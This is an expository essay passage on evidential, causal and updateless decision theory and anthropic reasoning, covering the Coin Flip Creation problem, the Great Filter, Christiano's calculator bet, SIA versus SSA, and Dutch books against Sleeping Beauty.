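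This reply doesn't depend on accepting an updateless theory. An EDT agent who considers the game before Omega appears will also calculate that being someone who presses costs her 50 cents on average. She would bind herself not to press if she could, but if she hadn't done so, she would later press. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, her advance judgement and her later choice agree.

A commenter under Oesterheld's post made a similar point about XOR blackmail, in which an EDT agent who has received a certain letter pays the blackmailer, although she would have committed beforehand not to pay. The commenter added that she might refuse even after reading the letter if she thought she could be in a simulation. The possibility of being in a simulation can also lead her not to press the button, if she doesn't count instances. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by simulating someone who holds the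 button, whether or not humanity has flourished. Every world then contains somebody with her observations. If she keeps the worlds at their prior probabilities, flourishing has a probability of 1/2 whatever she does, so she doesn't press. But if she weights worlds by how many instances they contain, and Omega is never wrong, the probability of flourishing is 2/3 if she presses and 1/3 if she doesn't, so she presses. Her answer again depends on how she counts observers.

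Somebody else asked whether the button differs in principle from the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In that story, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smoking is evidence of cancer even though it is harmless. This correlation comes from the lesion and exists before anyone makes an observation, whereas pressing is correlated with flourishing only among people with buttons. An EDT agent who binds herself in advance therefore avoids the trouble with the button, but doing so doesn't remove the evidence in the lesion case.

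### A coin that decides how the agent is built

Philosophers call cases like the smoking lesion medical Newcomb problems. EDT's defenders often answer that the lesion must work through something the agent can notice, such as a desire to smoke. Once she has noticed the desire, smoking gives her no further evidence about her health. In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Treutlein (2017) argues that she should act on the evidence as long as any remains, and offers a new problem to support this.

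Treutlein started from an earlier problem of Oesterheld's, in which the predictor looks only at a gene that correlates with taking one box or two. Dai had objected that if the predictor learns which genes matter by studying people's choices, updateless agents can all commit to taking one box and so make their own genes a sign of one-boxing. The gene would then work as an indirect simulation. Treutlein wanted a case where this couldn't happen.

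In the Coin Flip Creation problem, Omega shows you the two boxes from Newcomb's problem and tells you that it tossed a coin on the day it created you. If the coin landed heads, it built you to take only the opaque box in this situation, and it put a million dollars in that box. If the coin landed tails, it built you to take both boxes, and it left the opaque one empty. You don't know how it ensured your choice. It might have given you a whole decision theory or just added one fixed rule to an ordinary human brain.

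| Coin | What Omega built you to take | Opaque box | You get |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| tails | both boxes | empty | 1,000 |

Under EDT, taking one box is worth a million dollars because it shows that the coin landed heads, while taking both is worth a thousand. CDT recommends both boxes, as it does in Newcomb's problem. Treutlein thinks EDT is right. People who take one box end up rich. An EDT agent compares only histories that could happen, whereas a CDT agent imagines taking both boxes with the million inside and getting 1,001,000 dollars, which nobody ever does.

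In a second version, Omega builds you in the same way but then simulates your choice and fills the opaque box according to the result. Treutlein expects an updateless agent to take one box here, although he thinks she would probably take both in the original. This seemed odd to him, because the link between what you do and what you get is equally strong in both versions.

Many readers said that they had no choice if Omega had written their program. Treutlein answered that everyone is in this position, since physics determines what we do. Even an agent that knew its entire source code would have to treat its decision as open while making it. Besides, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has also made its prediction before you choose.

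In 2022, a defender of functional decision theory replied that this misses the difference between the two problems. In Newcomb's problem, we can ask which program we would want an agent to run, and the answer matters because the predictor responds to the program. In Treutlein's problem, the coin flip determines the program, so there is nothing left to recommend. By stipulation, the agent takes one box if the coin landed heads and both if it landed tails, and in the tails world no one could get more than a thousand dollars. The defender concluded that this isn't a proper decision problem and that the second version has the same fault.

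Another commenter went further, arguing that a deterministic agent can still respond to advice, but Omega has built these people so that no advice could change what they do. The critic, however, allowed that they could count as agents if Omega had given them a decision theory that leads to the required act.

A commenter under Treutlein's post had made a similar objection using a thought experiment about three gurus. One teaches CDT, one EDT and one logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory. Omega makes six children, three on heads and three on tails, and sends each guru one child from each group. In every pair, one child ends up with a million dollars and the other with a thousand. Each pair averages 500,500 dollars whichever theory its guru taught, so EDT isn't what made the rich children rich.

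Treutlein answered that if the gurus change how the children decide, they break the correlation the problem assumes. If they don't, Omega must have built the tails children to reject EDT or misapply it. This answer preserves the assumed correlation, but it means accepting that teaching EDT to more people would make none of them richer. His argument for EDT is therefore about what an individual should conclude from her own deliberation. It isn't a reason to build EDT into a machine, and Treutlein notes that we wouldn't toss a coin before creating one.

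An updateless agent's choice depends on whom she cares about. We can treat her program as fixed and suppose that Omega creates her only if the program fits the coin, and otherwise creates somebody else. If she cares equally about whoever Omega creates, her policy makes no difference, because the average is 500,500 dollars either way. If she cares only about herself, she takes one box, because then she exists on heads with a million dollars, whereas if she took both she would exist on tails with a thousand. The value she gives to not existing cancels out only because the coin is fair. A commenter on Treutlein's post also thought that a selfish updateless agent would take one box and that an altruistic one would be indifferent.

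Oesterheld thinks EDT seems to get this problem right but finds it unclear what LZEDT does. He doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that LZEDT's imaginary l-zombie is present in both the heads and tails worlds. The people in those worlds run different programs, and the problem doesn't specify which of them the l-zombie resembles. If the l-zombie's act correlates with that of whichever person exists, taking one box is evidence of heads, and LZEDT recommends it. If its program doesn't depend on the coin, its choice is no evidence of how the coin landed, and LZEDT is indifferent. Oesterheld added the l-zombie so that he wouldn't have to identify the agent in each world, but here he still has to specify how the l-zombie's act correlates with the agent's.

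### An early end or a late one

In 2010 Dai used a choice between two dates for the end of the world to argue about what counts as good news. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed that a "Great Filter" stops nearly all dead matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads through space. We have already survived the filter if it lies in our past, but we probably won't survive it if it lies in our future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that probes would find no trace of life on Mars, because evidence that life starts easily would make a late filter more likely.

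Dai's reply, *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, begins with Omega planning to toss a fair coin and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. Omega can toss it in one minute or in five years, and will follow the choice you would make a day before the five years are up. Today you should hope for the later date, since everyone then gets at least five more years. But with a day left, you might argue that choosing the early toss is safe, because you are still alive and so must have survived it. If you would reason this way, Omega tosses the coin in one minute.

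Dai then moves the early date to before you were born. A million years ago, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press a button, and tossed a coin. On tails, it did nothing. On heads, it set the device to destroy the Earth right after you press the button if it had predicted that you would, and destroyed the Earth immediately if it had predicted that you wouldn't. Suppose that Omega is never wrong, and that history up to now is worth 10, humanity's future another 100, and an Earth destroyed a million years ago zero.

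| Rule | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUDT | 60 | 55 | press |
| NBDT | 60 | 110 | don't press |
| PBDT | 60 | 55 | press |

Humanity has a future only if the coin landed tails, whatever you do. Dai thinks you should press because pressing gives humanity the million years up to now in the heads world. An NBDT agent observes that she is alive, infers that not pressing would mean the coin had landed tails, and does not press. PBDT agrees with SUDT only because this scale sets the utility of early destruction at zero. If we subtract 20 from every utility, PBDT values pressing at 40 and not pressing at 45, so it recommends not pressing.

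Dai concluded that if we would choose a late filter over an early one, we shouldn't call evidence of a late filter bad news. He still thought it could be right to spend heavily on preventing a late filter. Universes with late filters contain more civilisations at our stage, and so more copies of us whose efforts might help.

A commenter objected that a bad choice is different from bad news. The commenter argued that we should prefer a late coin toss to an early one, but prefer an early toss known to have landed tails to a late one that could still land heads. Another commenter gave the example of getting drunk, buying a lottery ticket and waking up to find that you have won, where buying the ticket was a bad decision but the win is good news. Dai answered that this makes sense only if you stop caring about the copies of you in other branches who lost, but he later admitted that he didn't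 really know why people divide news into good and bad, and that he might be wrong about the filter.

Fallenstein agrees with Dai about what to choose but not about how to take the news. If you could have the world destroyed now or a million years ago, you should choose now, so that humanity at least has the time it has already had. But you shouldn't be happy about it, or about learning that the Great Filter comes later than you had thought. In the doomsday device case, someone who follows Fallenstein's advice presses the button and then has an even chance of dying at once.

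## Many copies in one large universe: the calculator bet

In the last few cases, an agent's choice affected a world that might not be actual. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, pointed out in 2021 that updating can also lead an EDT agent to choose badly when everyone her choice affects certainly exists.

Suppose an agent gives a mathematical statement *X* a probability of 1/2 because it is too hard to work out in her head. Her calculator, which gives the wrong answer at random one time in a hundred, displays "true". Somebody offers her a bet that pays 1 dollar if *X* is true and costs her 1,000 dollars if it is false. Given the display, *X* is 99% likely, so if nobody else is involved, she expects to lose about 9 dollars and should refuse.

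Christiano then supposes that the universe is so large that *N* copies of the agent face the same choice, each with her own calculator, and that she cares about the copies' total winnings. He thinks such a universe is plausible, mainly because some accounts of quantum theory imply one. The copies who see "true" all decide as she does.

| | If *X* is true | If *X* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Copies who see "true" | 0.99*N* | 0.01*N* |
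| Their total in dollars if they bet | +0.99*N* | −10*N* |
| Probability if she updates on the display | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Probability if she doesn't | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With updating, an EDT agent values betting at

$$0.99\cdot 0.99N-0.01\cdot 10N\approx +0.88N$$

dollars, so she accepts. She would go on accepting until the possible loss reached 9,801 dollars, which are the odds for somebody 99.99% sure of *X*. Without updating, the bet is worth

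$$0.5\cdot 0.99N-0.5\cdot 10N\approx -4.5N$$

and she stops at a possible loss of 99 dollars, the odds for somebody 99% sure.

The first sum counts the display twice. It uses the display to raise the probability of *X* from 1/2 to 99%, and again to count copies, since 99 times as many see "true" if *X* is true as if it is false. An EDT agent who cares about everybody can't leave out the number of copies, since adding up what they all do is part of working out what her act indicates. Christiano therefore drops the update to 99%. He thinks the usual arguments for updating concern either how many observers would have seen what you see or which bets you should accept, and the EDT calculation already covers both.

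A CDT agent ignores the other copies' bets, so she has to update, and she refuses the bet. An EDT agent who cares only about her own winnings also refuses. The mistake also requires the calculators to fail independently. If one flaw made every calculator display the same answer, all *N* copies would see "true", and an updating agent would value the bet at about −9*N* and refuse.

### Readers who would take the bet

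One commenter on Christiano's post thought that the agent should accept the bet and that counting twice was justified. The commenter compared it with a version in which all *N* copies bet if she does, each on whatever her own calculator displays. In that version, 99% of them win and 1% lose whether or not *X* is true, for a total of about −9*N* dollars. In the original, the copies who see "false" don't bet, so nobody loses if *X* is true. The commenter considered this a real improvement that the second count correctly includes.

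The improvement is real, but the prior probabilities already account for it. Before anyone uses a calculator, the rule "bet if it displays 'true'" is worth −4.5*N*, better than −9*N* but still a loss. Another commenter replied that the problem comes from ignoring the copies who see "false". If someone offers them the matching bet against *X*, and the agent treats her choice as evidence about theirs, she refuses whether or not she updates.

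A learning process could make the same mistake. Another commenter imagined many identical learners, each rewarded according to the total that everyone wins. In each round, the organisers pick either the learners who saw "true" or those who saw "false" and offer them the bet. When the bet wins, 99% of the learners have just taken it and receive the reward, but when it loses, only 1% have taken it and receive the penalty. The learners come to favour betting even though it loses money overall.

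### Three ways to count observers

The 99% in Christiano's first calculation comes from a particular way of updating. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, compares three. Let *n(w)* be the number of observers in a world *w*, and *nₒ(w)* the number who observe *o*. Each rule multiplies the prior probability of *w* by a different factor and then rescales:

- the self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies by *nₒ(w)*, so worlds gain in proportion to how many observers share your evidence;
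- the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a maximal reference class multiplies by *nₒ(w)*/*n(w)*, as if you were a random draw from everyone in the world;
- SSA with a minimal reference class multiplies by 1 if anyone in *w* observes *o* and by 0 if nobody does.

(UDASSA, by contrast, weights observers by program length instead of counting heads.)

The first two rules disagree about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has forgotten Monday. Without knowing which day it is, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2 and "thirders" answer 1/3. The table assumes that only awakenings during the experiment count as observers, and that there are very many copies in the calculator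 case.

| Rule | Beauty's probability for tails | Probability of *X* after "true" |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 2/3 | 99% |
| SSA, maximal class | 1/2 | 99% |
| SSA, minimal class | 1/2 | 50% |

The third rule is the same as updating on existence, since it rejects only worlds where nobody has the agent's present observations. How much it rejects depends on how many copies of the agent the universe contains. If she is alone and *X* is false, there is only a 1% chance that anybody sees "true", so seeing it makes her 99% sure of *X*. With 10 copies, the chance that somebody sees "true" when *X* is false rises to nearly 10%, so she should be about 91% sure. With 100 copies she should be about 61% sure, and with 1,000 practically 50%.

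Her betting odds are 99 to 1 in all these cases. They come entirely from her belief when she is alone, entirely from the number of people who bet with her when there are a thousand copies, and from both in between. Updating on existence therefore doesn't make an EDT agent commit Christiano's mistake.

A commenter on his post generalised this. In a universe with enough space and randomness, observers of every kind exist whichever hypothesis is true, so the third rule excludes nothing and the agent is "updateless by default". In a small or very regular universe, the rule excludes some worlds, but this rarely changes what she should do, because her acts usually don't affect worlds she isn't in. The exceptions are games like counterfactual mugging.

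### Copies A and B

Christiano replied that "worlds where I don't exist" should only mean "worlds where my decision has no effects". He had illustrated this with a case in which someone splits you into two copies, A and B, who will live separate lives in separate but otherwise identical places. Each copy has a button. If A presses it, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses it, nothing happens.

If neither copy knows which one she is, an EDT agent presses, since she gains 50 cents on average. Now suppose A sees the letter "A" and B sees "B". B's choice doesn't matter, and A must decide whether to pay 1 dollar so that somebody else gets 2. An updateless agent pays, but a selfish agent who updates does not. Christiano thinks these agents differ in values, not beliefs, because both copies know all the facts. He also thinks this explains why an agent would want to become updateless before the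 split. Any two people could gain by promising to care about each other, and A and B are unusually well placed to do so because they start out as the same person.

If A and B both want as much happiness as possible, whoever has it, A presses without any promise. The case is harder when both are unselfish but only one of them exists. A, seeing her letter, would then lose a real dollar for the sake of a B who doesn't exist. Christiano accepts that this feels odd, but asks what it means to say that A doesn't exist in the world where B is real. B receives money in that world if A would press, so something there depends on A's decision. It therefore isn't clear that A doesn't exist there, and Christiano suspects that the puzzle comes from using the word "exist" carelessly.

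One can resist this by pointing to the unrun programs in Fallenstein's argument. There may be a fact about what A would do, and B's benefactor may act on it, even if nobody has had A's thoughts. Christiano's question shows that an agent who cares about results can't ignore such a fact just because nobody runs her program, but it doesn't show that A exists in the sense that B does.

The commenter who had called such agents "updateless by default" also distinguished between helping a copy who has had one different experience and helping a version of yourself who seems not to exist. Helping both looks reasonable, and a selfish agent might help neither. The commenter suspected that anyone who helps only existing copies is confused about existence, and that anyone who helps only the apparently non-existent is confused about personal identity. The first suspicion depends on accepting Christiano's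 account, since otherwise helping only people who exist is quite an ordinary preference.

His account also affects One Button Per World. If both worlds are real and the two agents always act alike, the problem is the same as One Button Per Agent, and an EDT agent doesn't press, whichever counting rule she uses.

If only one world is actual, as Oesterheld intended, Christiano's test still doesn't rule out world 2. Agent 1's decision is perfectly correlated with agent 2's decision there, so pressing is worth −24.5, as it is for LZEDT. But this makes it very easy for something to count as existing. On the same test, merge sort would exist wherever a screen displayed its answer. The test drops Oesterheld's distinction between an instance and a similar agent without giving someone who thinks the distinction matters a reason to abandon it.

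### Beauty's bets

DiGiovanni defends an EDT agent who updates by SIA or by SSA with the maximal class. He answers an objection that a bookmaker can exploit her with a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts one at a time but which together lose money whatever happens. He adapts an example from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, in which the bets come at different times.

With an extra 10 cents to make each bet attractive, Beauty's Sunday bet wins 15.20 dollars on heads and loses 14.90 on tails, so it is worth 15 cents on average. Each time she wakes, the bookmaker offers another bet, which loses 19.90 on heads and wins 5.10 on tails. A thirder who follows EDT gives tails a probability of 2/3 and assumes that on tails she takes the bet on both days, which makes it worth

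$$\tfrac13(-19.90)+\tfrac23\cdot 2\cdot 5.10\approx 0.17$$

dollars. She accepts everything and loses 4.70 whichever way the coin lands. On heads, she wins 15.20 and loses 19.90. On tails, she loses 14.90 and wins 5.10 twice.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a Dutch book that Christopher Hitchcock designed against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty buys a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes, she can bet 10 on heads at even odds. If she takes all the bets, she loses 5 either way. The table gives the value of each waking bet to four kinds of Beauty.

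| Beauty | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, halfer | 0 (a small bonus makes her accept) | −7.40 |
| CDT, thirder | −3.33 | −3.23 |
| EDT, halfer | −5.00 | −4.85 |
| EDT, thirder | −10.00 | +0.17 |

A CDT halfer never counts the second awakening, and an EDT thirder counts it twice. A CDT thirder counts it once, in her credence, and an EDT halfer counts it once, in the consequences of her bet. Briggs proved that these last two are safe from any Dutch book, provided that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

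DiGiovanni's first answer is that Beauty can protect herself if she can make commitments on Sunday. She has nothing to update on yet, sees that the two bets together guarantee a loss, and commits to taking only the first. If she can't make commitments, she thinks tails more likely by the time she wakes, and he sees no reason for her to turn down a bet that is good given what she now believes. The world in which the coin fell the other way had equal weight on Sunday, but it doesn't exist.

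Judged from Sunday, Briggs's waking bet alone costs an EDT thirder $4.85 on average. The Sunday bet only spreads that loss evenly over heads and tails, so it matters less than talk of sure losses suggests. On Sunday, she would pay almost $4.85 to bind herself to refuse the waking bet. DiGiovanni accepts this, just as he accepts that an agent in counterfactual mugging should commit to paying if she can do so before the coin toss, but needn't pay if the toss has always been in her past.

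A commenter found that odd, arguing that if agents generally bind themselves when they can, agents who stopped updating long ago will eventually do most of the thinking in the universe. The commenter thought it would be surprising if the correct way to form beliefs were one that almost nobody used. DiGiovanni replied that those agents had predecessors who bound them, and he had none. The commenter then asked why DiGiovanni shouldn't act today on a commitment he would have made at fifteen if he had known about the subject. DiGiovanni answered that no earlier self's perspective is his own, so he has no mistake to correct.

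### Beliefs that do not have to earn their keep

The deeper disagreement is over what justifies a way of updating beliefs. DiGiovanni rejects the view that it is justified only if it leads to good bets. He isn't certain that EDT is right, and the supposed errors also disappear if the agent is selfish. He thinks it would be strange if the probability of tails depended on Beauty's confidence in a decision theory or on how much she cares about other people.

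He also offers an argument for SIA and the maximal version of SSA that doesn't mention bets. The probability that you would observe *o* in a given world is the probability that you would exist there, multiplied by the probability that you would then be one of the observers who see *o*. If being "you" just means having some first-person perspective, you were equally likely to be any of the observers, so the second factor is *nₒ(w)*/*n(w)*. If you were bound to exist in any suitable world, this gives the maximal version of SSA. If worlds with more observers gave you more chances to exist, multiplying by *n(w)* gives SIA.

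A commenter objected that this assumes the point at issue. Someone might instead hold that you could only ever have been the person you are, which leads to the minimal version. DiGiovanni himself says this view has some merit. His argument shows that the other two rules are coherent ways to think about oneself, but not that anyone has to adopt them.

The same commenter compared him to someone who sees two working recipes for purple paint, one adding red before blue and the other adding it after, and concludes that red should go in twice. DiGiovanni answered that SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do, so they aren't two recipes for the same thing. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, from March 2026, he argues more generally that a strong feeling that an option is right isn't itself a reason to choose it, and can only point us towards possible reasons. That would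 count against rejecting the calculator bet just because 99.99% looks absurd. But Christiano also explained which quantity the agent had counted twice, and that explanation is a reason by DiGiovanni's standard.

DiGiovanni's position is harder to accept in a case that another commenter posed to Christiano's readers. A ticket costs 10 dollars and has a 1% chance of winning 100. The agent wants only to give money to charity, and she can cheaply make copies of herself. She considers a plan to buy the ticket and, if it wins, create 1,000 copies who have exactly the thoughts she is having now. 1,001 people would have these thoughts if she is going to win, but only one if she is going to lose, so under SIA, committing to the plan raises her probability of winning to 91%. She expects to give 91 dollars instead of 10, so she buys the ticket. DiGiovanni grants that conclusions like this are counterintuitive,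 but he groups them with the smoking lesion as cases where an EDT agent acts for the sake of good news, which he is willing to accept.

### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's proof gives EDT halfers a guarantee only if Beauty's evidence never varies. In Conitzer's example of what can happen when it does, researchers wake Beauty on both days, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One coin flip determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

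Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for one that returns 33 if it landed "opposite". Suppose the room is white. Three of the four ways the coins could have landed include a white room, each exactly once, so she gives "opposite" a probability of 2/3. All three counting rules agree on this. A CDT agent expects to get back 22 for her 24 and refuses. An EDT agent reasons that she would make the same choice in a black room, which gives

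$$\tfrac23\cdot 18-\tfrac13\cdot 24=4$$

so she accepts. With the first bet, she loses 2 however the coins land.

She errs because she updates on existence, the mildest of the three rules, and so excludes a world that matters to the bet. If Monday's room was black and Tuesday's was grey, nobody wakes in a white room, so she gives that world a probability of zero. It is also the only world in which her willingness to bet in black rooms only loses money. An agent who kept all four worlds would value the policy of taking the second bet at −3 and refuse. In a universe with very many Beauties, each with her own coins, somebody would wake in a white room whatever happened in any one experiment. An EDT agent who updated only on existence and cared about all the Beauties would then refuse the bet.

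Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable unless she has a special reason to believe the colour affects her decisions. If we see Kim be kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. The case doesn't depend on amnesia, since two Beauties who share a bank account, one in white rooms and the other in black, lose in the same way. He is less sure that the two-person case shows irrationality, because groups of rational people sometimes do badly together, although they usually have conflicting aims and these two don't.

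Readers have drawn different lessons from this result. DiGiovanni says that if even the minimal rule can lead to a sure loss, sure losses are no reason to prefer it to the other two. A commenter on Christiano's post concluded that an EDT agent shouldn't update on observations at all. The result supports both claims, since the only EDT agent in the comparison that avoids the loss is the one that doesn't update.

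According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Oesterheld and Conitzer also published a Dutch book in 2024 against EDT with the maximal version of SSA, and a proof that EDT with the minimal version does as well as the best policy chosen in advance. As DiGiovanni understands the proof, it requires that the people who act as the agent does are exactly those who share her evidence, and that she cares about their winnings as much as her own. Conitzer's coloured rooms violate the first condition because the white and black rooms look different.

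DiGiovanni adds a case where it fails in the opposite direction. Ten people close their eyes, and a coin toss decides whether one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket or all ten do. Anyone in a red jacket may take a deal that wins 5 dollars if there is one jacket and loses 1 dollar if there are ten. Someone who sees her red jacket and uses the minimal rule still assigns each coin outcome a probability of 1/2. If she cares only about her own money, or thinks the others may well choose differently, she can value the deal at 2 dollars and accept. Before the toss, the same deal was worth −25 cents to her. Her valuation changes because she doesn't update on seeing her jacket, which leaves the number of jackets out of her calculation when it should have been counted once.

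Other work has kept the two standard pairings, EDT with halving and CDT with thirding. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies two alternatives to choosing the best policy in advance, one of which combines EDT with a generalised form of halving. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer found that under CDT, when the payoffs from different awakenings add up, a thirder always does as well as she could have hoped beforehand, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by arguing that CDT doesn't suit the problem, because it leads Beauty to assume she could choose differently at her other awakening. This argument deals with Hitchcock's bets but not with the coloured rooms, where a halfer who switches to EDT loses.

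*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) changes what Beauty wants instead of what she believes. If she bets to maximise the growth rate of her wealth, her bets before and during the experiment are consistent and nobody can make a Dutch book against her. This doesn't help Christiano's agent, who wants the largest total.

It is less clear whether the argument extends to mathematics. Take two independent statements, each with a probability of 1/2, and let *X* be the claim that both are true. The agent proves the first, which raises the probability of *X* from 1/4 to 1/2. Suppose that as many copies elsewhere have tried to prove the second statement as have tried to prove the first, and that everyone who tries to prove a true statement succeeds. Once she has her proof, she knows that twice as many copies hold a proof if *X* is true as if it is false. An EDT agent who thinks all these copies would choose as she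 does will risk up to 2 dollars to win 1 on *X*. But before anyone starts work, half of the expected proofs occur in cases where *X* is false, so she loses on average whenever she risks more than she could win.

The commenter who devised this example thought it weaker than the calculator bet, partly because such situations are rarer. But it is awkward for LZEDT, which ignores ordinary observations but updates on mathematical facts. If the imaginary l-zombie has the proof, and the l-zombie's choice correlates with the choices of both groups, LZEDT recommends the same losing bet.
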